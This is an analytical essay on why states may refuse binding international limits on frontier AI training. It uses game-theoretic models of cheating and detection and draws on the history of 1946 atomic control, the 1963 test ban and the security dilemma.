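# Relative-Gains Fears and Expected Secret Cheating as Barriers to Binding Limits on AI Development

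## What a binding limit asks of a state, and why it may refuse

A binding limit on AI development is an international rule that caps the AI systems states and their companies may build, and that no party may drop whenever it likes. Researchers have proposed such limits, mostly with the United States and China in mind, because they fear developers will build systems nobody can control. The usual objection is that neither government would agree. The limit might leave a government's rival better placed even if both sides kept it, and might give the rival a lasting lead if only the rival broke it. Governments raised much the same objection to the atomic control plans of 1946.

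Most proposals would limit frontier training runs, each of which produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer first trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

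"Compute" means both the chips, data centers and electricity used in AI development and the amount of calculation they perform. Engineers measure that calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It lists Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known, though newer models may well have passed it.

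### Prior approval

Under prior approval, or licensing, a developer needs an outside body's permission to start a training run or release a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), has published a detailed draft of such a system. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

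Suppose a Chinese company wants to start a run in that middle band. China must declare the run to the agreement's technical body before it begins, disclose all the training code and data, and estimate the total FLOP. The body's staff examine the data under supervision and may refuse the run solely because they lacked enough access. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Training cannot begin until both countries' inspectors approve it in writing, and either side may withhold approval or make it conditional on changes. During the run, the technical body can request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

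Under a milder form of licensing, national governments make the decisions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty) describes governments that authorize only developers who submit to oversight. The 2025 paper gives 10²⁶ FLOP as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny, which only a few companies reach, once or twice a year. The burden on industry is light, but each government has to trust the other's licensing office.

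Proposals also differ on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which give a numerical threshold for a ban, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of those four would have prohibited a training run the size of Grok 4's, while the other two would have licensed or monitored it.

A limit on training runs also leaves out much of the work of developing AI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024, and 12 and 23 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, respectively. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Scher and colleagues cover some of this work by defining a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, but their draft does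 not restrict anything below 10²² FLOP.

A voluntary pledge asks much less of a state, because the government still decides for itself when to train and can start again whenever it changes its mind. Prior approval gives that decision to someone else, and even when a run is approved, the wait delays only the states that comply. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If a review held up an American run for that long while a Chinese laboratory trained without declaring anything, the lead would be gone.

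A state that complies also loses its fastest way to respond to suspected cheating. Under a pledge, it could start its own training run the next day. If runs need prior approval, it has to prove the breach, break the rule itself, or withdraw. Treaties commonly allow withdrawal, but only after notice. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far.

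Limits can be more or less binding. Finke assumes that signatories cannot switch off each other's chips, so a state's main reason to comply is to protect its reputation. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explore a stronger version in which AI chips obey rules that several states must approve and periodically renew. They point out that a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the mechanism could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign the next renewal.

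### Three fears

People often run together three reasons for refusing such a bargain. They need different remedies, so it is worth keeping them apart.

A state may trust its rival completely and still fear an uneven bargain. Its absolute gain is what it gets from an agreement compared with having no agreement, while its relative gain is what it gets compared with its rival. Suppose a cap protects the United States and China equally from an AI disaster. Both gain in absolute terms, but the country that was ahead also gives up its lead, so the other gains more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their draft. International relations scholars disagreed through the 1980s and into the 1990s about how much weight states give to relative gains. Inspections cannot resolve the fear of an uneven bargain, because it does not depend on anyone cheating. Better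 terms might resolve it, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country behind could offer concessions until the leader finds the agreement worth joining.

The fear of being cheated is a fear of covert defection, which means breaking an agreement in secret while appearing to comply. Unlike open withdrawal, which gives the other side some warning, covert defection may give none until it has produced a breakout, an advance beyond the agreed limits that succeeds before the other side can respond.

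A low limit is much easier to break in secret than a high one, at least for a state that wants to go only a little past it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same efficiency, a thousand would need about 12 days. They think intelligence services can probably locate data centers down to about 10,000 H100s, and they rely on the host country's authorities to help find smaller ones, which would be of little use if the host government were cheating. A run on the scale of Grok 4 would occupy a thousand H100s for some 16 years, or 100,000 for about two months, and Scher and colleagues consider a site with more than 100,000 hard to hide.

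The remaining fear is that suspicion will reinforce itself. A state with no wish to cheat may still train in secret because it expects its rival to do so. Scher and colleagues predict that under any scheme in which countries volunteer their chips for monitoring, China will assume that the United States is hiding some, and the United States will assume the same about China. Each then has a reason to keep a hidden reserve, and the discovery of either one would look like proof of bad faith.

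### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can separate the temptation to cheat from the suspicion that a rival will. Each state either keeps the limit or trains in secret. A state's payoff is T if it cheats alone, C under joint restraint, R in an open race, and S if it keeps the limit while the rival cheats. (Textbooks often use R for the reward of cooperation, but in these tables it stands for the race.) Each cell lists State A's payoff first, then State B's.

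In the prisoner's dilemma, T, C, R and S are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps the limit | B trains in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A trains in secret** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B complies, A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 2 by cheating and 1 by complying. Cheating is better in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both end up in the race with 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both complied. Trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain of its rival's honesty still does better by cheating.

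The trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt or assurance game, swaps the top two payoffs, so C is 4 and T is 3, while R and S stay at 2 and 1.

| Trust dilemma | B keeps the limit | B trains in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A trains in secret** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the best reply to compliance is compliance, and the best reply to cheating is cheating. Joint restraint and the race are both stable, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects of the other. Let p be the chance, in A's eyes, that B will comply. Complying brings A an average of pC + (1 − p)S, and cheating brings pT + (1 − p)R. Complying is at least as good when

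p ≥ (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)]

which is one half in this table. The more joint restraint is worth compared with cheating alone, the less trust a state needs. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use 10 for joint restraint, 2 for cheating alone, 1 for the race and 0 for being cheated (reading the unequal cells of their table in the order their argument requires). With those numbers, A should comply even if it gives B only one chance in nine of being honest.

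Neither table covers Deadlock, the game theorists' term for the case where a state prefers the race. A strong enough fear of an uneven bargain produces Deadlock by pushing C below R. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round pays each player 2 if both race and only 1 if both are careful. Joint caution pays more over the whole game only because racing builds up a risk of disaster, and only if that risk can climb above about 13 percent. In a true Deadlock, better inspection would not help, because the states have no bargain to protect.

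Researchers disagree about whether AI fits either table. Katzke and Futerman argue that it fits the trust dilemma, while Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that the answer depends on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be.

### How much detection is enough

Return to the prisoner's dilemma, where temptation is the problem, and suppose that B keeps the limit. A considers a secret run. With probability q, B finds out in time and abandons the limit too, which leaves both in the race, and A gets R. Otherwise A gets away with it and receives T. On average, cheating brings A

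qR + (1 − q)T

while compliance brings C. Compliance is at least as good when C ≥ qR + (1 − q)T, which rearranges to

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

With the payoffs in the first table, the threshold is (4 − 3) / (4 − 2), or one half. If the chance of timely detection is one half, a state does equally well by cheating or complying, and if the chance is higher, it does worse by cheating. In the trust dilemma T is smaller than C, so the threshold falls below zero. A state that is sure its rival will comply would therefore comply without being inspected, though it may need inspections of its rival to become sure.

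The ranks 1 to 4 are enough to tell the games apart, but the threshold depends on the distances between payoffs. If cheating alone would bring a decisive advantage, a lead so large or lasting that the other side cannot recover, and this is worth 10 instead of 4, the required chance of detection rises to seven in eight. If the race looks disastrous and is worth 0 instead of 2, with the other payoffs as in the table, the required chance falls to one in four. Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is about how much a state would gain by cheating alone and how bad a race would be.

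Detection counts toward q only if it comes before the breakout, so a satellite picture of a hidden data center that arrives afterward adds nothing. The formula also assumes that a caught cheater drops back to an even race. That seems optimistic, because a state caught halfway keeps whatever it has learned and perhaps a half-trained model. If being caught still leaves it with 2.5 instead of 2, the threshold for q rises from one half to two thirds. If being caught leaves it with more than 3, even certain detection will not deter it. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that quick detection keeps the first cheater's chances of winning the race that follows close to even, while slow detection may let it build a substantial lead.

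Detection also has to lead to a response. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a government will restart development after a timely finding if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk, which it will not always be. If A thinks B would act on only half of the violations it discovers, B must detect every violation to deter A as much as if it detected half and acted on all of them. Ambiguous evidence makes a government more likely to hesitate. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the agreement collapses as soon as either side detects any violation. Few governments would end a treaty over one refused inspection, though, and Aarne and Petrie concede that real violations range from that to training a forbidden model in a secret data center.

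Finally, the formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose an honest state sets off the alarm with probability f, and the agreement then collapses into the race. Honesty is then worth less than C, and with the payoffs in the first table the threshold becomes (1 + f) / 2. A false-alarm rate of 20 percent raises the required chance of detection from 50 to 60 percent. Game theorists have studied these complications for decades in other settings, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) cites earlier models with false alarms, missed violations and late discovery. An inspectorate can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger proof before it accuses anyone, but it will then miss more real breaches, which lowers q.

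## 1946 to 1963: atomic control, the test ban and the first models of cheating

A 1946 American plan for controlling atomic energy changed what counted as a breach to try to avoid a trade-off between false alarms and missed breaches.

### Warning signals

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the United Nations was setting up an Atomic Energy Commission to look for a way to control them. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants what the United States should propose there. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, and three company executives. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is known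 as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The consultants began by looking for a workable inspection system and concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not work.

A plant that makes fuel for power stations does much the same work as one that makes bomb material, so inspectors enforcing a simple ban on bombs would have to judge what the owner meant to do with the product. They would also need to know as much as the plant's operators, because they could not search effectively for a factory that ran on a principle they had never heard of. By one estimate, guarding a single uranium enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would take the job, whose rewards they called "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They also expected suspicion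 to create more suspicion.

So they proposed to take the dangerous work away from states. An international Atomic Development Authority would own and run the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and would do all research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do the safer work under license. A country that wanted a research reactor would send its design to the Authority for approval and lease the fuel from it. The Authority's scientists would visit from time to time to do research and to inspect. This resembles the prior approval that Scher and colleagues now propose for AI, except that the Authority would also have owned the essential material.

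Under this arrangement anyone else's uranium mine would be illegal, whatever its owner intended. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of such a mine a "red light", and thought other states could act on it without waiting for evidence that somebody was misusing the ore. Building a plutonium reactor or interfering with an international plant would be an equally clear signal. The rule reduces false alarms, because people are unlikely to open a uranium mine by accident. It also makes breaches harder to miss, because a secret bomb program requires many forbidden steps and inspectors need to find only one. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the host state to let inspectors in.

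All this depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and that rich deposits of it are found in relatively few places. The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

A state might still seize an international plant on its own soil, and the Authority could not defend its plants against the host country. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries. A state that seized those within its borders would reveal what it was doing, and its rivals would have similar ones to use. In the previous section's notation, the consultants were trying to lower T, the payoff from cheating alone, toward R, the payoff from an open race.

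The time other states would have to react depended on what the violator took. If it diverted the fuel from one licensed power reactor, Barnard and colleagues thought it might need two or three years to make a few weapons. The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN that June, estimated that a state could build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a production plant, and perhaps sooner if it had prepared in secret. These are early estimates of a response window, the period after a breach begins in which other states can still respond.

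The longer estimate assumed that licensed reactors would burn "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed a state could not use in a bomb without a major effort to purify it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that this belief was misguided and that the mistake was plausibly foreseeable at the time. Other scientists attacked the idea within weeks, as did Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project. Without denaturing, the licensed reactors were more dangerous than the plan assumed, and the warning time was probably shorter.

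### Controls first or the ban first

Baruch kept the international Authority but put much more emphasis on punishment. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offenses that should carry fixed penalties, including running a dangerous project without the Authority's license. He also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their vetoes to block action in cases of atomic cheating.

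The two governments disagreed most stubbornly about the order of steps. Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Acheson's committee had already pointed out that nothing in the consultants' plan required the United States to stop production at the start. The plan began with a survey of the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its deposits early. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this sequence as a hidden American veto, since Washington would give up little in the first stages and could abandon the process partway through without losing much. To reassure American readers, the consultants had similarly written that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would still have its own plants and be in a favorable position.

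Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days after Baruch spoke. States would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy the ones they had within three months of its entry into force. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council, with the veto intact, would handle scientific exchange and compliance.

Gromyko objected to the American plan to put controls in place before banning the bomb in a February 1947 debate, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He argued that the American proposals aimed at a monopoly and put off the ban indefinitely, because a full control system would take a long time to work out. Meanwhile, he said, the United States was still making bombs and using them to pressure other countries. If the Soviet government had accepted Baruch's terms, it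 would have given up its secrecy early, while the United States kept its bombs and had a large say in when the controls were good enough.

Washington feared the reverse. It would have had to destroy its bombs within months, before anyone had tested the inspections, while a Soviet program might continue in secret. According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, American leaders saw Soviet troops as a threat in Europe and relied on the bomb to offset them while US conventional forces were rapidly demobilizing.

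Either order would have left one side keeping the limit while its rival did not throughout the transition, even if both governments were honest. Smaller stages would have shortened each period of exposure, but one side would still have had to move first in each stage.

The American order also had a drawback for the United States. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might shorten a capable rival's five-year effort by as much as a year. Once the plan was in full operation, the United States would have lost nearly everything that set it apart. Barnard and colleagues accepted this because they did not expect the monopoly to last anyway. They wrote that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

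Baruch and Gromyko spent much of their energy arguing over the Security Council veto. Gromyko objected that abolishing it would treat the great powers as likely violators from the start, although he was willing to let the inspection body decide some questions by majority vote. Acheson and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, up to and including war, whatever the Security Council did. They seem to have been right, but Baruch had told the American public that the point was vital, which left him little room to give way.

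Moscow did change its position on inspection. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that they appeared to oppose verification altogether. The next month Foreign Minister Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. Neither man changed his position on which steps should come first. At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

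### Whether any version could have succeeded

Historians disagree about how sincere the two governments were, and so about whether better terms could have saved the plan. On the American side, Zaidi and Dafoe accept that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report was a sincere proposal. They suggest that Baruch hardened its terms partly out of vanity and partly to protect the United States if the plan failed. They also cite the historian Shane Maddock's harsher view that Baruch designed his plan as an obvious propaganda ploy.

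The best evidence on the Soviet side is a set of cables between Stalin and Molotov from the last months of 1946, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Both men followed the talks closely, but Holloway does not take this to mean that they thought an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Gromyko was an interested party speaking long after the events, but his claim is consistent with the program's early start.

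Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the failure. They also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. Some historians think Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. If there was a missed chance, it was probably in 1945, before Stalin's program gathered speed and before the two governments fell out over Iran, Turkey and Soviet spying.

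By the second half of 1946, the negotiations over atomic control look more like Deadlock than like either of the games in which both sides would gain from a bargain. Stalin seems to have preferred a race to any agreement that left him without a bomb. Baruch and his colleagues preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Groves usually told people that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. A more accurate forecast might have made Washington more interested in a deal, but it would not have changed Stalin's mind.

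### Three inspections or seven

The next serious attempt, a ban on nuclear tests, was more modest because it would have left existing weapons alone. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating over it in 1958. An outside state could detect most tests without permission. An explosion in the atmosphere throws up radioactive debris that drifts across borders, and an American weather plane had picked up traces of the first Soviet test over the North Pacific.

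An underground test may leave nothing for outsiders to measure except a tremor, and seismologists could not always tell such a test from an earthquake (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). A cheater could also muffle the signal by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. In 1959, the physicist Albert Latter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, calculated that a big enough cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of about 300. In a small American experiment in 1966, the factor was closer to 70. Opponents of a test ban emphasized such calculations. Supporters replied that the digging would be very hard to hide and that a state caught doing it would face serious consequences. Both sides made technical claims, but they could not determine scientifically how much risk was acceptable.

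Settling what had caused a suspicious tremor required an on-site inspection. The United States at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and gradually reduced its demand. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, believing that an American negotiator had said two to four would be enough. The negotiator denied saying so. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three a year and the United States was asking for seven. They also disagreed on other matters, including how the inspections would work. Daley points out that the figures of three and seven were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and that no technical expert had produced either.

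Invented figures can illustrate the difference between three and seven inspections. Suppose seismographs record 20 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognize a test site. Three inspections would catch the test 15 percent of the time and seven would catch it 35 percent of the time. Under the payoffs in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, deterring cheating takes a 50 percent chance of detection, so neither three nor seven inspections would be enough. But one test may not be worth much to a weapons designer. If three of the 20 tremors are tests, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 40 percent with three inspections and 75 percent with seven, so seven would deter a small program of tests and three would not. Better seismographs could have left fewer tremors unexplained, in which case three inspections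 might have been enough.

Moscow also saw every visit as an opportunity for spying. American U-2 planes had photographed Soviet territory from 1956 until the Soviet Union shot one down in 1960, and inspectors traveling to an earthquake zone might see things unrelated to earthquakes. Scholars later called this problem the transparency-security trade-off. Even if it was not cheating, the Soviet government would have exposed itself to four more visits a year and gained only American confidence in return.

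The treaty the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Each party could check for banned tests from outside the others' territory with its own instruments, known as national technical means, so none had to admit inspectors. A party could withdraw on three months' notice. The quarrel over inspections may not fully explain why the treaty left out underground tests, because weapons laboratories in the United States and the Soviet Union also wanted to keep testing. The Soviet Union tested underground until 1990 and the United States until 1992.

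### After detection

While diplomats negotiated over the number of inspections, a small group of American strategists, several of them connected with RAND, were asking what purpose inspections served. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961. They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. In Daley's summary, they treated arms control as an enlargement of military strategy. On this view, a government should compare the agreement, including the cheating it would fail to notice, with the arms race it would face otherwise. It does not need to trust its enemy or catch every breach.

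Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, raised a harder problem the same year in the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?". He thought negotiators had concentrated on how to discover a violation and neglected what would happen next. A state that expects to be caught may still cheat if it expects the other side to do little about it. The injured government has to convince its own public and its allies, perhaps with evidence it would rather keep secret. It also has to find money for new weapons and accept the risk of a confrontation, while the violator denies everything or claims that the other side cheated first. Iklé had in mind the 1930s, when Britain and France knew that Germany was rearming in violation of the Versailles treaty and responded weakly. Gan's point about AI agreements, that a government will not always find it worthwhile to act on what it discovers, derives from Iklé's.

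Events soon provided a partial test. The three nuclear powers had observed an informal moratorium on testing since late 1958. On September 1, 1961, after preparing in secret, the Soviet Union began a large series of atmospheric tests. The explosions were impossible to miss, and the Kennedy administration had no doubt that it should respond. It resumed underground testing within two weeks. But because it had not kept itself ready to test in the atmosphere, it did not do so until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet series began.

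### The inspection game

An inspector with few inspections has to decide when to use them, and a potential cheater will try to guess when. Melvin Dresher, a RAND mathematician who had helped devise the experiment behind the prisoner's dilemma, analyzed this as a game in a 1962 memorandum on arms control. A simpler version of his game shows the main idea.

Each year State A either inspects or does not, and State B either complies or cheats. If B complies, A loses 1 by inspecting, for the trouble and expense, and nothing otherwise. A loses 10 from a breach it misses but only 5 from one it catches, because it can still respond. The 5 includes the loss from inspecting. B gains 4 if it cheats undetected and loses 6 if caught. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

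| Inspection game | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A inspects** | −1, 0 | −5, −6 |
| **A stays home** | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If A always inspected, B would always comply, and A would be wasting money on inspections. If A stopped, B would start to cheat, and A would want to inspect again. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own, both sides choose at random with particular odds.

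If A inspects with probability p, cheating brings B an average of −6p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 10p, and complying brings 0. B will therefore always cheat if p is below 0.4 and never cheat if it is above 0.4. B is willing to randomize between cheating and complying only when p is exactly 0.4.

Let v be the chance that B cheats. A's average payoff is −(1 − v) − 5v, or −1 − 4v, if it inspects and −10v if it doesn't. The two are equal when 6v = 1, so v is one sixth.

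In equilibrium, A inspects two years in five and B cheats one year in six. B cheats undetected one year in ten. Neither cheating nor inspection stops entirely, because A would have no reason to pay for inspections if B never cheated, and B would cheat every year if A never inspected.

Each side's odds depend on the *other* side's payoffs, which leads to some surprising results. Suppose A's allies agree on a harsher punishment, so that B loses 16 instead of 6 when caught. B still cheats one year in six, but A now inspects one year in five instead of two in five. If inspections become half as expensive, however, B's cheating falls by half, to one year in twelve, because A would inspect every year if B cheated more often than that.

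A can do better if it can bind itself. If it publicly commits to inspecting at random slightly more than 40 percent of the time, and B believes it, B does best by always complying, and A's average loss falls from about 1.67 to about 0.4. In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler worked out this advantage of committing first. But A has to keep paying for inspections that never find a violation, and legislatures tend to resent that expense.

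Iklé's problem can be added to the same table. Suppose A punishes only a fraction r of the breaches it finds, and B keeps its full gain of 4 from the rest. Cheating then gains B an average of 4 − 10pr, so A must keep pr at 0.4 or above to deter it. If A punishes less than 40 percent of the breaches it finds, B will cheat even if an inspector is there every year.

Dresher's own game adds a limited supply of inspections, which the other side can count. In the smallest case, A has one inspection to use over two periods, and B can cheat at most once. A gains 1 if it catches B, loses 1 if it misses a breach, and gets 0 if B never cheats. If A uses its inspection in the first period, B can safely cheat in the second. If A saves it, B would be caught cheating in the second period but could have cheated safely in the first.

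Let x be the chance that A inspects in the first period. If B cheats in that period, A's average is x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1. If B waits to see what A does, A's average is −x. The two averages are equal when x is one third, so A should save its inspection for the second period two times out of three. B should cheat in the first period one time in three and otherwise wait, cheating in the second only if A has used its inspection. A's average is then −1/3, and B cheats in five games out of nine.

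Dresher solved longer versions by working backward from the last period, and *Recursive Inspection Games* extended his method to states that may cheat more than once. The annual quotas under discussion in 1963 had the same weakness as the small game, because the host country would always know how many visits it had received. If the Americans had used all seven by September, the host could have tested in October without fear of a visit.

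## 1978 to 1993: the security dilemma and the dispute over relative gains

The inspection games of the 1960s assumed that one side might want to cheat. Political scientists later asked why it would want to, and whether two governments that only want to be left alone could still end up in a race. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained how they could.

Jervis, an American scholar of international politics, started from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe and provoke a response. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening other people, but the navy Britain needed before 1914 to protect its shipping could also seize German trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

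A British army memorandum of 1903 shows how an official's reasoning can lead to a race. W. G. Nicholson was considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would merely have wasted some money. He therefore favored building. Jervis noticed that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which is outcome C in the notation used earlier for the two games. He had compared only T, S and R.

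Jervis thought that S, the payoff from keeping an agreement while the rival cheats, contributed most to the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, so it has less reason to cheat out of fear. American officials disagreed about whether the United States could safely wait when they debated a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the program thought the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

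On this account, agreements do best when a state would lose little by being cheated and a lot if the agreement broke down. But if both sides think a race would be worse than being cheated, so that R is below S, they are playing a game called Chicken, in which a state that expects its rival to cheat does better to keep complying. Each side then has a reason to announce that it will race whatever happens, so that the other gives way. Arguments for AI limits that stress how disastrous a race would be could encourage such announcements if a government concludes that its rival would tolerate almost any cheating to avoid a race.

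### Four worlds

Jervis argued that the strength of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage. Defense has the advantage if a state can offset each dollar of its rival's attacking forces for less than a dollar, and if it does better in a crisis by waiting to be attacked than by striking first. The second is whether the weapons that protect a state differ from those it would need to attack. A line of forts can only defend, while tanks can either invade or stop an invasion. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Jervis accepted that nobody could draw a clean line, but pointed out that most countries at the disarmament conferences between the world wars had agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful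 to an attacker.

The two variables give four possible worlds, each with different prospects for agreements.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and agreements are very hard to reach. | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe at once. Agreements can survive some doubt. |
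| **They can be told apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. A ban on offensive arms gives warning if each side watches closely. | Doubly stable. States can easily accept a ban on offensive arms and have less need of one. |

Europe's leaders before 1914 believed they were in something close to the doubly dangerous world. They expected a short war that whoever moved first would win, so they armed heavily and mobilized fast. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Mistaken beliefs about a new technology can therefore produce a race that the technology does not justify.

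In most periods of history, defense has had the advantage, but offensive and defensive weapons have looked alike. A state in that position cannot tell a rival's intentions from the types of weapons the rival buys, although the amount the rival spends gives some evidence. The state also has time to respond slowly, which makes late or ambiguous findings from inspectors easier to tolerate. If offense has the advantage, a state may not have that time, even when it can recognize an offensive weapon. It has to react to early signs, some of which will be false alarms.

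In Jervis's nuclear example of the doubly stable world, both superpowers relied on missiles carried by submarines. These missiles could destroy cities in retaliation, but they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were of little use for finding the other side's submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to strike back.

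When governments can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, an obvious step is to agree to ban the offensive ones. Jervis could cite only a few treaties of this sort. One was the set of naval agreements from the Washington conference of 1921–22. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. These terms made it harder for either country to attack the other, because Japan's navy was too small to defeat the American fleet far from Japan, and the American fleet would have had no protected bases beyond Hawaii.

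Jervis expected inspection to help in a trust dilemma, where each side would comply if it thought the other would. Inspection can relieve immediate worries and give some warning, though even perfect inspection cannot show what a rival's next government will want. Splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones can also relieve worries, because a state that loses one round loses little and can stop.

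Frontier training runs seem to belong in the table's top row. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help its owner repair or exploit them, and its training run looks much the same either way. A ban on "offensive" AI would therefore be hard to enforce at the training stage, which is one reason to limit all runs above a certain size. It is less clear which column AI belongs in, because that depends on whether a state with a lead could use it to do serious damage before the other side caught up.

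### The liberal argument

In the 1980s, scholars called liberal institutionalists accepted much of the realist picture, in which states have no government above them and pursue their own interests, but thought that international institutions could make cooperation last. The best known was Robert Keohane, who published *After Hegemony* in 1984. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, described three influences on whether states cooperate without a central authority: the payoffs, the number of players and the importance of future dealings, which theorists call the shadow of the future.

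The effect of the future is easy to calculate for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two states play it every year, and each complies until the other cheats and then races forever. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next year compared with this one. Complying forever is worth C / (1 − w). Cheating brings T this year and R in every later year, or T + wR / (1 − w). Complying is at least as good when

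w ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

This is the same fraction as the chance of detection needed to deter a single act of cheating. With the earlier payoffs, next year has to count at least half as much as this year.

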